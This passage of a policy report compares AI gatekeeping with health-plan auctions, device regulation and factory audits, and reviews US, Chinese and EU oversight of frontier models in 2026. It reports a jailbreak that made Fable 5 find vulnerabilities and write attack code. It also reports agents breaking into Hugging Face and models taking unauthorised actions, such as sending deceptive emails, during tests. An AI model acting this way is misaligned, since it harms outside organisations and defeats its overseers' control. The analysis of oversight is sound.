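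Their result fits the circle model's exclusive contract better, since consumers give up choice for a lower price. A sponsor that can run such an auction would probably admit fewer firms than Che and Gale predict. Ho and Lee's results also suggest that which insurers a sponsor admits matters more than how many.

Most of the evidence on quality goes against Che and Gale. Shepard and Wallace describe a leading cancer hospital in New York that no Medicaid plan covered before 2005. When one plan added it, the plan's number of cancer patients rose by about 50%. The payments the plan received did not cover these patients' costs, and it dropped the hospital the following year. Several competing plans, all approved by the state, therefore offered less than cancer patients wanted.

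A sponsor can demand high quality and still get too little of it, because a high-scoring written bid does not guarantee good care. Most states choose Medicaid insurers almost entirely on criteria other than price, which looks like a bias toward quality. States also set minimum numbers of doctors, but many of the doctors listed in plans' directories do not see Medicaid patients.

### What does not carry over to AI

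Adverse selection is the biggest difference in costs between health insurance and AI. Cuesta and Tebaldi's $250 gain becomes a loss of about $120 without the saving in average cost, which comes largely from ending insurers' competition for healthy customers. An AI developer's costs depend mainly on how much customers use its systems, and it can charge by use. Flat-rate subscriptions create a mild version of the problem because heavy users cost more than they pay, but this is a much weaker reason to choose a single supplier than adverse selection is in health insurance.

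Health insurers can also stay in business after losing a contract. Many already have networks of doctors for other customers, so they can bid again a few years later. A frontier developer that lost access to most of its buyers might be unable to pay for its next model, which would leave the alliance with fewer bidders next time.

A patient normally belongs to one plan for a year, whereas a company can use several AI systems on the same day and send each task to whichever does it best. The $490 that people lose when they are left with one insurer is therefore weak evidence of what an AI customer would lose. The timing also differs, because a state takes 18 to 24 months to choose its Medicaid insurers, and in that time an AI developer may replace the submitted model several times.

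The most important difference between health plans and AI systems is how much they can harm outsiders. A bad health plan mostly hurts its own members, apart from problems such as infectious disease and unpaid hospital bills, so an auction that scores plans by their value to consumers accounts for most of a plan's effects. If an AI alliance used the same formula, developers would have a reason to cut safeguards that protect only outsiders, just as insurers in the simulation cut quality when the score gave it no weight.

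## Evidence from drug, device and audit gatekeepers

Medical device regulators and factory auditors have to judge whether something is dangerous. That is closer to the work of a frontier AI gatekeeper than judging what a health plan is worth to its members, which is mostly what a sponsor does. Economists have measured how many firms these regulators and auditors keep out and how often they pass something they should fail.

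### The first firm waits longest

Carpenter's theory of regulator reputation predicts that the first drug for a disease wins approval more easily than later ones. Stern (2016), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found the opposite for the most dangerous medical devices, which need the FDA's approval before sale. The first firm in a new device category waited 34%, or 7.2 months, longer than its followers, which implies about 28 months for a pioneer and 21 for a follower. Stern estimates that such a delay costs at least 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. The delay also uses up 16% to 21% of the time a pioneer can expect to have the market to itself, according to the Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*.

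Approval times depended little on how novel a device's technology was. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* reports that even familiar devices were delayed if the FDA had given them a new product code, the label that marks a category. Approval times fell once the FDA published guidelines on what an application should contain, by about 40% according to Stern (2014), an earlier version of *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*. Much of the pioneers' extra wait therefore seems to come from unclear criteria, although the FDA may publish guidelines at about the time it comes to understand a category, which could also speed up approval.

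Small firms are less often pioneers. In the 2014 version, financially constrained firms made up a 25% to 52% smaller share of pioneers than of followers. The delay may well discourage them, but they may also lack the money to invent a new kind of device. Firms that give up before applying do not appear in the FDA's records.

### What happened when approval became lighter

Better evidence on entry comes from products whose rules changed while the rules for similar products did not. The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes. Class III approval requires clinical evidence. In Class II, a firm usually has to show only that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Class I generally requires little more than registering the factory. In a survey of 204 mostly young companies, the average cost to a firm was $75 million in Class III and $24 million in Class II. *Regulating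 the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) followed device types that the FDA moved down a class and compared them with similar types that it left alone.

The FDA moved 12 device types from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. The number of firms submitting their first ever device then rose by 600%, but from a very low base: from one firm per device type every ten years to about seven. Patent filings and new devices more than doubled. Submissions rose by about 850% among firms with the least experience of FDA delays and by about 50% among those with the most. This difference would fit with established firms having an advantage because they know how to deal with the regulator.

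The move from Class II to Class I had a smaller effect on entry. The number of new firms filing patents rose by 72%, with no clear change among established firms. Prices of outpatient procedures that used the devices fell by 32%. The 32% estimate covers only 15 device types, which Rogers matched to procedures using a language model. When human experts did the matching, the estimated fall was about 13%.

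Lighter approval affected safety differently in the two cases. After devices moved to Class I, reported hospitalisations fell by 61% to 71% compared with similar devices. Rogers attributes this to liability. In the 1990s, manufacturers sued by injured patients could often cite Class II review in their defence, but manufacturers of Class I devices could not. Safety improved less among small firms, which can escape large damages by going bankrupt. It did not improve after a round of deregulation in 2015, when manufacturers had already lost the defence. The threat of lawsuits seems to have partly substituted for regulatory review, and may have been more effective.

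For devices that moved from Class III to Class II, the results are much less reassuring. Rogers found no consistent change in serious injuries, but the preferred estimate points to a sizeable rise in hospitalisations. In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, a response to an earlier version, Fiedler described the injury results as mixed and somewhat noisy. With only 12 device types, a study could easily miss a real increase in harm. The FDA chose these types because it thought lighter rules would be enough, so the results are weak evidence about devices it kept in Class III.

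The age of the technology matters too. Rogers estimates that moving a device type from Class III to Class II makes reported incidents more serious on average if the type has been around for less than about 30 years, and less serious if it is older. For the move to Class I, the turning point is 63 years. Both estimates are imprecise. Still, strict review plausibly does more good before regulators and manufacturers have learned how a product fails. Every frontier AI system is far younger than either threshold.

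### How long should testing last?

The evidence on entry shows that approval keeps firms out, but not whether it keeps out too many. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, tried to find the best length of testing for coronary stents, the small tubes that hold open narrowed heart arteries. In Europe, private organisations called notified bodies certify that stents are safe. The FDA also requires proof that they work, which often means a large randomised trial.

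Between 2004 and 2013, European doctors could choose among 39 stents on average and American doctors among 11. Over the whole period, 109 stents were on sale in Europe and 21 in the United States, according to Penn LDI's *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*. Stents sold in both places reached Europe ten months earlier. In return for waiting, American doctors knew more about the stents they used. Researchers had published a clinical trial for 85% of the stents the FDA approved, with an average of 1,313 patients. For stents sold only in Europe, the figures were 20% and 280 patients.

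Many stents were on sale in Europe while their American trials were still running, so Grennan and Town could observe how European doctors reacted to the trials. Use of these stents grew and became steadier over time. Neither happened with stents that were not in American trials. Doctors learned practically nothing from ordinary use, which is unsurprising because nobody systematically recorded which patients got which stent and how they fared.

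From these patterns, Grennan and Town estimated how quickly trials reduce uncertainty. After T months of testing beyond the European requirements, the variance of doctors' beliefs about a new stent's quality is

σ²(T) = 1 / (1/σ_Q² + 1/σ_EU² + T/σ_A²)

Here σ_Q² is the variance in quality among new stents, σ_EU² is the noise in the European tests and σ_A² is the noise in one month of American trials. Carpenter's regulator learns by the same rule. The three terms in the denominator are estimated at about 10, 19 and 1.6T, so the European tests are as informative as nearly 12 months of American trials. Each extra month adds 1.6 to the denominator, but this reduces the variance by less as the denominator grows.

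The table shows what the information is worth if the products on sale and their prices stay the same. The middle column is the share of patients who receive a stent after a doctor examines their arteries. The last column is the average shortfall, in dollars of health benefit, between a chosen stent and what the doctor expected of it.

| Testing before sale | Patients who receive a stent | Average shortfall per stent |
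|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | $1,096 |
| European requirements | 24.0% | $560 |
| 6 months more | 26.4% | $429 |
| 12 months more | 27.9% | $348 |
| 18 months more | 29.0% | $292 |
| 24 months more | 29.7% | $252 |

The first six extra months of testing reduce the shortfall by $131, but the last six reduce it by only $40. Each month of testing also delays patients' access to a new stent by a month and costs its manufacturer an assumed $1.6 million. The best time to stop testing is when another month of information is worth no more than the added delay and expense.

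Grennan and Town simulated ten years of the European market with trials of different lengths. Total surplus was highest with 16 or 17 months of testing beyond the European requirements, and was 3.9% to 6.3% higher than under those requirements alone. The lower figures assume that the cost of testing discourages some firms. The FDA's actual requirements delayed stents by an average of ten months, or 17 months for the newer kind that releases a drug, and Grennan and Town could not statistically distinguish American policy from the best one. They estimate that Europe tested too little, but European doctors also learn from American trials, which weakens the case for more testing there. Allowing for this reduces the best extra length to between six and 13 months, and the gain to between 1.0% and 2.7%.

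A demanding standard can be worthwhile even if it greatly reduces entry. With 12 extra months of testing, 76 new stents would enter over the decade if the cost deterred nobody, but only 32 if firms stayed out whenever they expected to lose money. The first stents to drop out are worse than average, so patients lose less than if average stents had dropped out. Counting the developers that stay out is therefore not enough to show whether a gatekeeper admits too few.

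The best length also depends heavily on how informative the tests are, and long testing is most useful when they are moderately informative. If trials were only a fifth as informative, the best policy would be at most one extra month. If they were five times as informative, it would be nine to 11 months, because doctors would know enough sooner, and total surplus would rise by 12.6% to 14.5%. If doctors learned as much from ordinary use as from trials, and monitoring cost nothing, the best policy would be no extra testing before sale, and surplus would be up to 18% higher than with no such learning.

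Both the American and European systems already checked basic safety, so the study measures the value of learning how well stents work and provides little evidence about removing safety checks. It counts gains to patients and manufacturers, and a bad stent harms hardly anyone else. It also treats the set of inventions as fixed, although a manufacturer that expects a long delay may never develop the product. Patents run from the date of filing, so a longer assessment leaves less time to profit from them. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* reports that, until recently, the claim that delays under Europe's newer device rules reduce innovation rested largely on firms' own reports. A 2026 model estimates that three more years of protection for the riskiest devices would raise development effort aimed at Europe by about 13%, but the estimate depends on the parameter values its builders chose.

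In an influential 1973 study of drugs, Sam Peltzman judged testing much less favourably, concluding that the 1962 requirement to prove effectiveness had reduced welfare. Grennan and Town point out that he studied a different product in a different period, and that his analysis did not address how much information a regulator should require.

### Auditors chosen and paid by the factories

Factory pollution mainly harms people who neither own the factory nor buy its products, so customers have little reason to demand honest audits. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to submit an annual audit but chose and paid the auditor themselves.

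The system had strong formal safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements they reported.

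The researchers put about half of the experiment's 473 plants under new rules. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

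Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% of the independent ones. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits.

The new rules reduced false passes by about 80%. Reported pollution rose by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old rules, while actual pollution fell by 0.21. Anyone who judged the reform by the audit reports alone would have thought it made pollution worse. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants, so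 an honest report could have serious consequences.

Some firms audited plants under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones cannot explain the whole improvement. Higher fees alone did not make honest auditing more profitable. Duflo and colleagues estimate that a proper audit cost 26,000 rupees more than a skimped one, while average pay rose by only 21,000. An auditor who expected no checks would still have earned more by inventing the readings.

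The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeated measurements together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues did find non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. Some cheating continued, since auditors under the new rules still reported too many readings just below the limit. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that Gujarat's regulator nevertheless adopted part of the package, requiring random assignment of auditors from 2015.

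### The PIP breast implants

A private evaluator can also fail without falsifying anything. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, needed a notified body's certificate to sell breast implants in Europe, and hired the German company TÜV Rheinland to assess it. PIP secretly filled many implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. In a 2017 judgment on a German patient's claim, the Court of Justice of the European Union recorded that TÜV Rheinland had made eight visits to the factory between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, and had never inspected PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had put PIP implants into several hundred thousand women.

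The court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, though they had to act on evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The European Union has since required notified bodies to make unannounced visits and test samples.

The PIP case shows that this kind of failure is possible and how it came about, but a single case cannot show how often notified bodies fail, because certificates that cause no trouble attract no attention. It also cannot show whether a public agency would have caught a determined fraudster sooner, or whether TÜV Rheinland looked less carefully because PIP was paying. A few laboratory tests or a check of PIP's purchases might have exposed the fraud, so the lack of independent checks may have mattered as much as the fee. In Gujarat, by contrast, the researchers could compare hundreds of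 plants and found widespread false reporting where factories chose and paid their own auditors.

### When accidents are too rare to count

Delay and unclear criteria can keep AI developers out of the market even when accidents are rare. A licensing body can also tell applicants what evidence to submit before any disaster has occurred, although clear instructions do not make its tests better at detecting danger. If Stern's results apply to AI, such instructions would most help the first developer of a new kind of system, and would help small developers more than large ones.

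Rare harms make it much harder to choose the length of testing. A trial of 1,313 patients, the average for FDA-approved stents, has an 88% chance of missing a harm that strikes one patient in 10,000. If no patient in the trial suffers the harm, regulators can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about one in 440. For an AI system that might cause a catastrophe once in many millions of uses, a few more months of ordinary trials would reveal almost nothing about that risk. In Grennan and Town's model, longer testing is not worthwhile when it reveals so little. But a gatekeeper might still be right to refuse the system or restrict who can use it, because a catastrophe would do far more harm than a bad stent could.

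Learning after release does not protect against a harm that society might not survive. Liability is also limited, because the damage from a catastrophe could exceed everything a developer owns. Even the largest AI company would then be in the same position as Rogers' small device manufacturers. Insurance could make more money available for victims, and Rogers suggests requiring it of small firms, but insurers would also struggle to price a danger with no record of claims.

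The Gujarat reforms apply better to AI because engineers could check an auditor's work without waiting for harm to occur. A licensing body could assign evaluators, repeat a random sample of their tests on the same version of an AI system, and pay them according to how closely the results matched. In the scheme of Bova and colleagues, payments had to be much larger if the government discovered only one failure in five. In Gujarat, repeating a fifth of the measurements was enough because every auditor produced many readings, which made habitual cheating easy to spot. Repeating a test can show that an evaluator ran it and reported the result honestly, but both the evaluator and the checker will pass a dangerous system if the test cannot detect the danger.

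## Government review of frontier models in 2025 and 2026

American officials began restricting frontier models in June 2026, before they had settled how to test them. Until then, the government had tested models by agreement with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to share models with the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to reviews before release in May 2026, according to techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026). Developers probably delayed no launches at the government's request in 2025. In June 2026, officials asked OpenAI to limit a launch, the first such request to an American AI company before a model's release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

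### An order that created no licence

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities", which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government would choose those partners together, giving the government influence over buyers as well as sellers.

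A draft from May allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final order allows 30. The wait before general sale can be longer because the public usually gets a model after the trusted partners do, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. The order does not clear a model automatically when the 30 days run out, and it gives developers no rights they can enforce in court.

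Some officials had talked of an "FDA for AI". Under the final order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. Tech Policy Press reads the order as forbidding that approach, but the wording is narrower and left the government whatever powers it had under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

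Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack. When the government learned of their report, it imposed the export controls of 12 June. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, called this the first known American use of such controls.

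Reports differ on how long the episode lasted. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on 30 June and users regained access on 1 July. The controls therefore lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 was off sale for 19. De Mooy (2026) also gives 19 days in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. Bove (2026) rounded down to two weeks in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* rounded up to three. Customers who bought through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services waited longer.

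Whether the government was right to act depends on how much Fable 5 added to what attackers could already do. Anthropic tried Amazon's examples on other models, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same attack code. If those results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 prevented very little harm, because an attacker could have used another model.

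Anthropic also wrote that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The company stood to benefit from that conclusion, and outsiders have little evidence to check it against. De Mooy notes that the administration reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments.

To settle the matter, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming and passes them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Customers got a slightly worse product, while most of any benefit went to people attackers might otherwise have harmed. A sponsor serving only buyers would have had little reason to ask for this change.

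The dispute led Anthropic to start drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, the techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to find. The comparison with existing tools would favor developers that release later. Once one company sells a model with a dangerous ability, a jailbreak that unlocks the same ability in the next model scores low. That is sensible if an attacker needs only one model, but the leading developer would have to take most of the precautions.

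### A limited launch for GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when two White House offices asked it to limit the launch. On 26 June it released the model to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved the companies' participation. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes this more mildly, as a preview for trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI got clearance on 7 July for a public launch on 9 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

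| Model | Restriction | Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Nobody could use it | 12 June | 1 July | 19 |
| Mythos 5 | Nobody could use it | 12 June | 26 June, when the government approved access for some US organisations | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 | About 20 companies could use it | 26 June | 9 July | 13 |

OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary. Fortune (2026) contrasts this with the case of Anthropic, which disputed the order but had to take its models offline. However, OpenAI agreed to the limits two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, which weakens the contrast. De Mooy thinks developers probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying. OpenAI objected to making this kind of process the long-term default, saying it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those defending against cyberattacks.

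These delays are shorter than the extra months that Stern found for pioneering medical devices, but an AI model also has much less time before something better replaces it. If we assume that a model leads the market for 90 days, a 19-day interruption uses up 21% of that time, close to the share that Stern's pioneers lost, and a 30-day review would use up a third.

Both episodes took place before the voluntary framework existed, so they show what the government can do by improvising but provide little evidence of how a review under settled rules would work.

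### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. Officials met companies the next day to discuss the contents, and companies that were not invited learned nothing, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. It remained unpublished in October, when Conner was still asking which models it covered and whether developers could share them with foreign governments.

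According to leaked details reported by Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, the rulebook covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined which abilities or risks qualify. Under the rulebook, developers should submit a model when it is almost ready for launch. Officials then keep it in a high-security environment, and the developer's staff apparently have limited access during the review.

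Frontier developers use new models for their own research before selling them, so a month of limited access under that last condition could slow work on the next model as well as delay sales of the current one. The condition could also make people safer. In July, an unreleased OpenAI model was involved when the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A review that covered only what customers can do would have missed that danger.

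The White House would not comment to Axios on its plan to keep the framework private, but some reasons for secrecy are clear. A published benchmark would show attackers which abilities worry the government most, and developers could train their models to get the right score. Developers also hand over trade secrets during a review. De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should stay classified, but points out that the government has combined secret assessments with public thresholds before. For example, export rules for encryption specified key lengths, so a company could tell whether they applied to its product.

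Nobody has found an equally good threshold for AI. Computing power used in training is easy to measure in advance, but later training can make a model more dangerous without putting it over the threshold. De Mooy would therefore use a public threshold only to decide which models to examine more closely. That seems right, and it would reveal very little about the tests.

The administration has argued more openly for speed. The order's stated aim is to deploy the best technology rapidly against threats, and it mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models for cyber defence. Early access gives defenders time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get the same tools. TechTarget reports that Victoria Espinel, head of the industry group Business Software Alliance, praised this phased approach. The value of early access depends on whether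 the right defenders get it. De Mooy estimates that roughly 100 organisations have access and complains that nobody has published the criteria for joining. A hospital outside that group benefits from repairs to widely used software but gets no head start on finding flaws in its own systems.

Scott Kupor, a member of the administration's AI task force, makes a different argument for speed in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He says that if America slows down, its adversaries will carry on. This is a serious objection to a long industry-wide pause, but a much weaker one to a two-week check of one model, particularly if America leads by more than two weeks.

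People who agree on little else have criticized the secret framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stronger federal rules, told its followers that a rulebook known only to technology companies doesn't work. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, described "a behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that he expected to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. Representative Lori Trahan, who is co-sponsoring a bill on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency in charge.

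The American arrangement was in practice a licence for the two models that leading developers most wanted to sell that month. Apart from Fable 5's first three days on sale, neither model reached the general public until officials agreed. Fenwick adds that the federal government is also an important customer for many developers, which gives them another reason to cooperate. An ordinary licensing body publishes its conditions, gives reasons for refusing an application and lets the applicant appeal. Under the American arrangement, officials could delay a release without providing those protections, which may be worse than a formal licence for a new developer planning an expensive training run.

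### Who lost out?

The documented delays affected OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, and neither permanently lost access to the market. These cases do not fit a simple story in which established developers use a gatekeeper to shut out newcomers, but they also provide little evidence about entry. Both companies could afford to wait, had technical staff to send to meetings with officials and already had working relationships with CAISI. Before its models returned, Anthropic spent ten weeks working with several parts of the government on the approach behind the June order, something a start-up could hardly do.

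The table also covers only three models, two of which came from one company and share one underlying model. Even if the three were independent cases chosen at random, a gatekeeper that permanently refused 63% of models would have a 5% chance of refusing none of them. The table would also omit any developer that cancelled a project because it feared a refusal, just as the FDA's records omit device makers that give up before applying.

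Secrecy about the review framework seems more likely to harm small developers than the short delays were. The medical devices Stern studied won approval faster after the FDA published guidelines for applicants. OpenAI and Google can make up for missing guidelines by asking officials what they want. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wants the White House to publish the framework.

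The framework reportedly excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so their developers can release them without waiting for the government. But Nolan's sources worry that customers will come to prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval, and some companies do not know whether they could submit an open-weight model voluntarily. The exemption helps developers whose customers care about speed but hurts those whose customers care about official approval. It is too early to say which effect is larger.

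The exemption is harder to defend on safety grounds. It appears to cover the powerful open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which Nolan describes as the ones that worry Washington most. If Anthropic's tests were accurate, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could do everything that got Fable 5 taken off the market. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, so reviewing one before release would be more useful than reviewing a closed model. But American officials have little power over a Chinese company that publishes its model at home.

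### Did review make developers spend more on safety?

Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's cyber safeguards in the month before launch. The export controls came later, so they cannot have caused the increase. The prospect of government review may have contributed, because Anthropic was already talking to officials and could see that some kind of review was coming. The company moved these people from other teams, so its total safety spending may not have risen. If any of them had been doing other safety work, part of the increase took staff away from that work.

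Anthropic's actions after the controls are easier to attribute to the government. It built the new classifier, started paying closer attention to outside reports of jailbreaks and promised a team to monitor them around the clock. It also promised technical staff and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing, without saying how much. The broad definition of safety spending also includes the delay, and losing 19 days of sales probably cost Anthropic much more than training the classifier.

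The promised staff and computing power would ease the government's shortage of both. But Carpenter and Ezell warned about regulators that depend on developers for information, and a regulator that also borrows a developer's engineers and computers may find it harder to be strict with that developer. Companies that can't afford to offer such help may look uncooperative by comparison.

Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time, measured on Nvidia's older A100 chip, for automated searches for jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, this would cost $1.4 million, or about 0.03% of the $5 billion that Denain and Wu estimate OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. A large number of computing hours is therefore poor evidence of a large effort. The $1.4 million leaves out staff, outside testers and the cost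 of running safeguards after launch, so it greatly understates OpenAI's safety spending.

Neither company's announcement gives its safety spending in dollars or includes an auditor's confirmation of the figures, and Anthropic's prospectus does not list safety among its main costs. Nobody can estimate how much review changed spending without audited figures from before and after June, both for developers that faced restrictions and for those that did not.

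The summer's security incidents make the later months even harder to interpret. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had breached other organisations during safety tests. These disclosures came after the June launches, so they can't explain the extra work that Anthropic and OpenAI did before launching. But they could explain almost anything that developers spent from August onwards, because a company whose models have breached another organisation has good reason to hire security staff with or without a government review.

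Safety testing caused some of the incidents. According to Nolan, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet because Irregular, an outside testing company, had misconfigured a cybersecurity evaluation. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, internet access and turned off important safeguards. In July, the two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5, including sending deceptive emails. Because the safeguards were off, this doesn't show that American officials were wrong to clear either model. But requiring more tests can harm outsiders, so a gatekeeper that does so should also require developers and evaluators to spend money on containing the tests.

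### Auditors by the end of December

The incidents and the political reaction to them are a more likely cause of the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies monitor their models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an external auditor checks both, and an independent committee of the board reads the audit reports and makes sure managers fix any problems. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement.

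Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force, the task force to which Kupor belongs. It is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Its members met the six signatories on 3 December and set dates for parts of the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place, and aim to hold the first board committee reviews by then.

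An auditor hired on time may therefore start work a month before there are agreed minimum standards to audit against. Each company also hires its own auditor, an arrangement that led to widespread false reporting among factories in Gujarat. Errors would probably be smaller here, because frontier developers have more to lose from a scandal than a textile plant and a large audit firm may want to protect its name. But the basic incentive is the same, and the accord does not provide for anyone to repeat the auditors' tests.

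Kupor has suggested a partial remedy, in which auditors report to company boards while the government keeps the power to verify compliance. He said officials would not "sit around and wait" for companies' own assurances. If the government checked a random sample of the auditors' tests, the arrangement would be much more like the reformed system in Gujarat.

The accord may restrict entry less than a licence would, since companies that have not signed it can still sell their models. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission and helps lead the task force, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to obtain regulations that protect them from competitors. His warning should also apply to the secret framework. If established developers know what officials want and newcomers don't, the established developers gain some of that protection even without a new regulation.

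### Registration in China and supervision in Europe

China's rules are much closer to approval before sale. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The rules do not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China.

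The tests mainly concern what a service will say. A technical document from 2024 lists 31 risks, including undermining socialist values, discrimination, violations of commercial law and infringement of people's rights. A developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In a sample of 1,000 or more, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should. Without the last requirement, a developer could pass by making its service refuse almost everything. Developers must also check samples of their training data for illegal content.

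By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed national registration, 238 of them that year, and the authorities have registered more since. Compulsory approval can therefore coexist with many sellers when the conditions are clear and cheap enough to meet. But most of those services are nowhere near the frontier, and the total leaves out companies that failed or never applied. The registrations also provide little evidence about safety spending on catastrophic risks, because a developer can spend a lot on keeping politically sensitive answers out of its service without making a cyberattack or a biological weapon any less likely.

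The European Union lets developers sell a general-purpose model without prior approval. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required them to document new models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The law presumes such a risk when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that they will reach it. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

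The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the sale of a model, have the model withdrawn, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A small developer in Europe has to pay for documentation, and for testing if its model is powerful enough, but it does not have to wait for permission before it has a product to sell. The disadvantage is that the Commission may discover a danger only after people have started using the model. It could then restrict a closed model like Fable 5, much as the Commerce Department did. Restrictions may come too late for an open-weight model or one that has already helped someone carry out an attack.

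## Buyers and insurers as gatekeepers for AI

Governments also buy AI systems, and a buyer can reject a developer even without a licensing law. The US federal government most closely resembles the sponsor in the economic models, because one agency negotiates with suppliers and other agencies then choose among those suppliers.

### Federal purchasing

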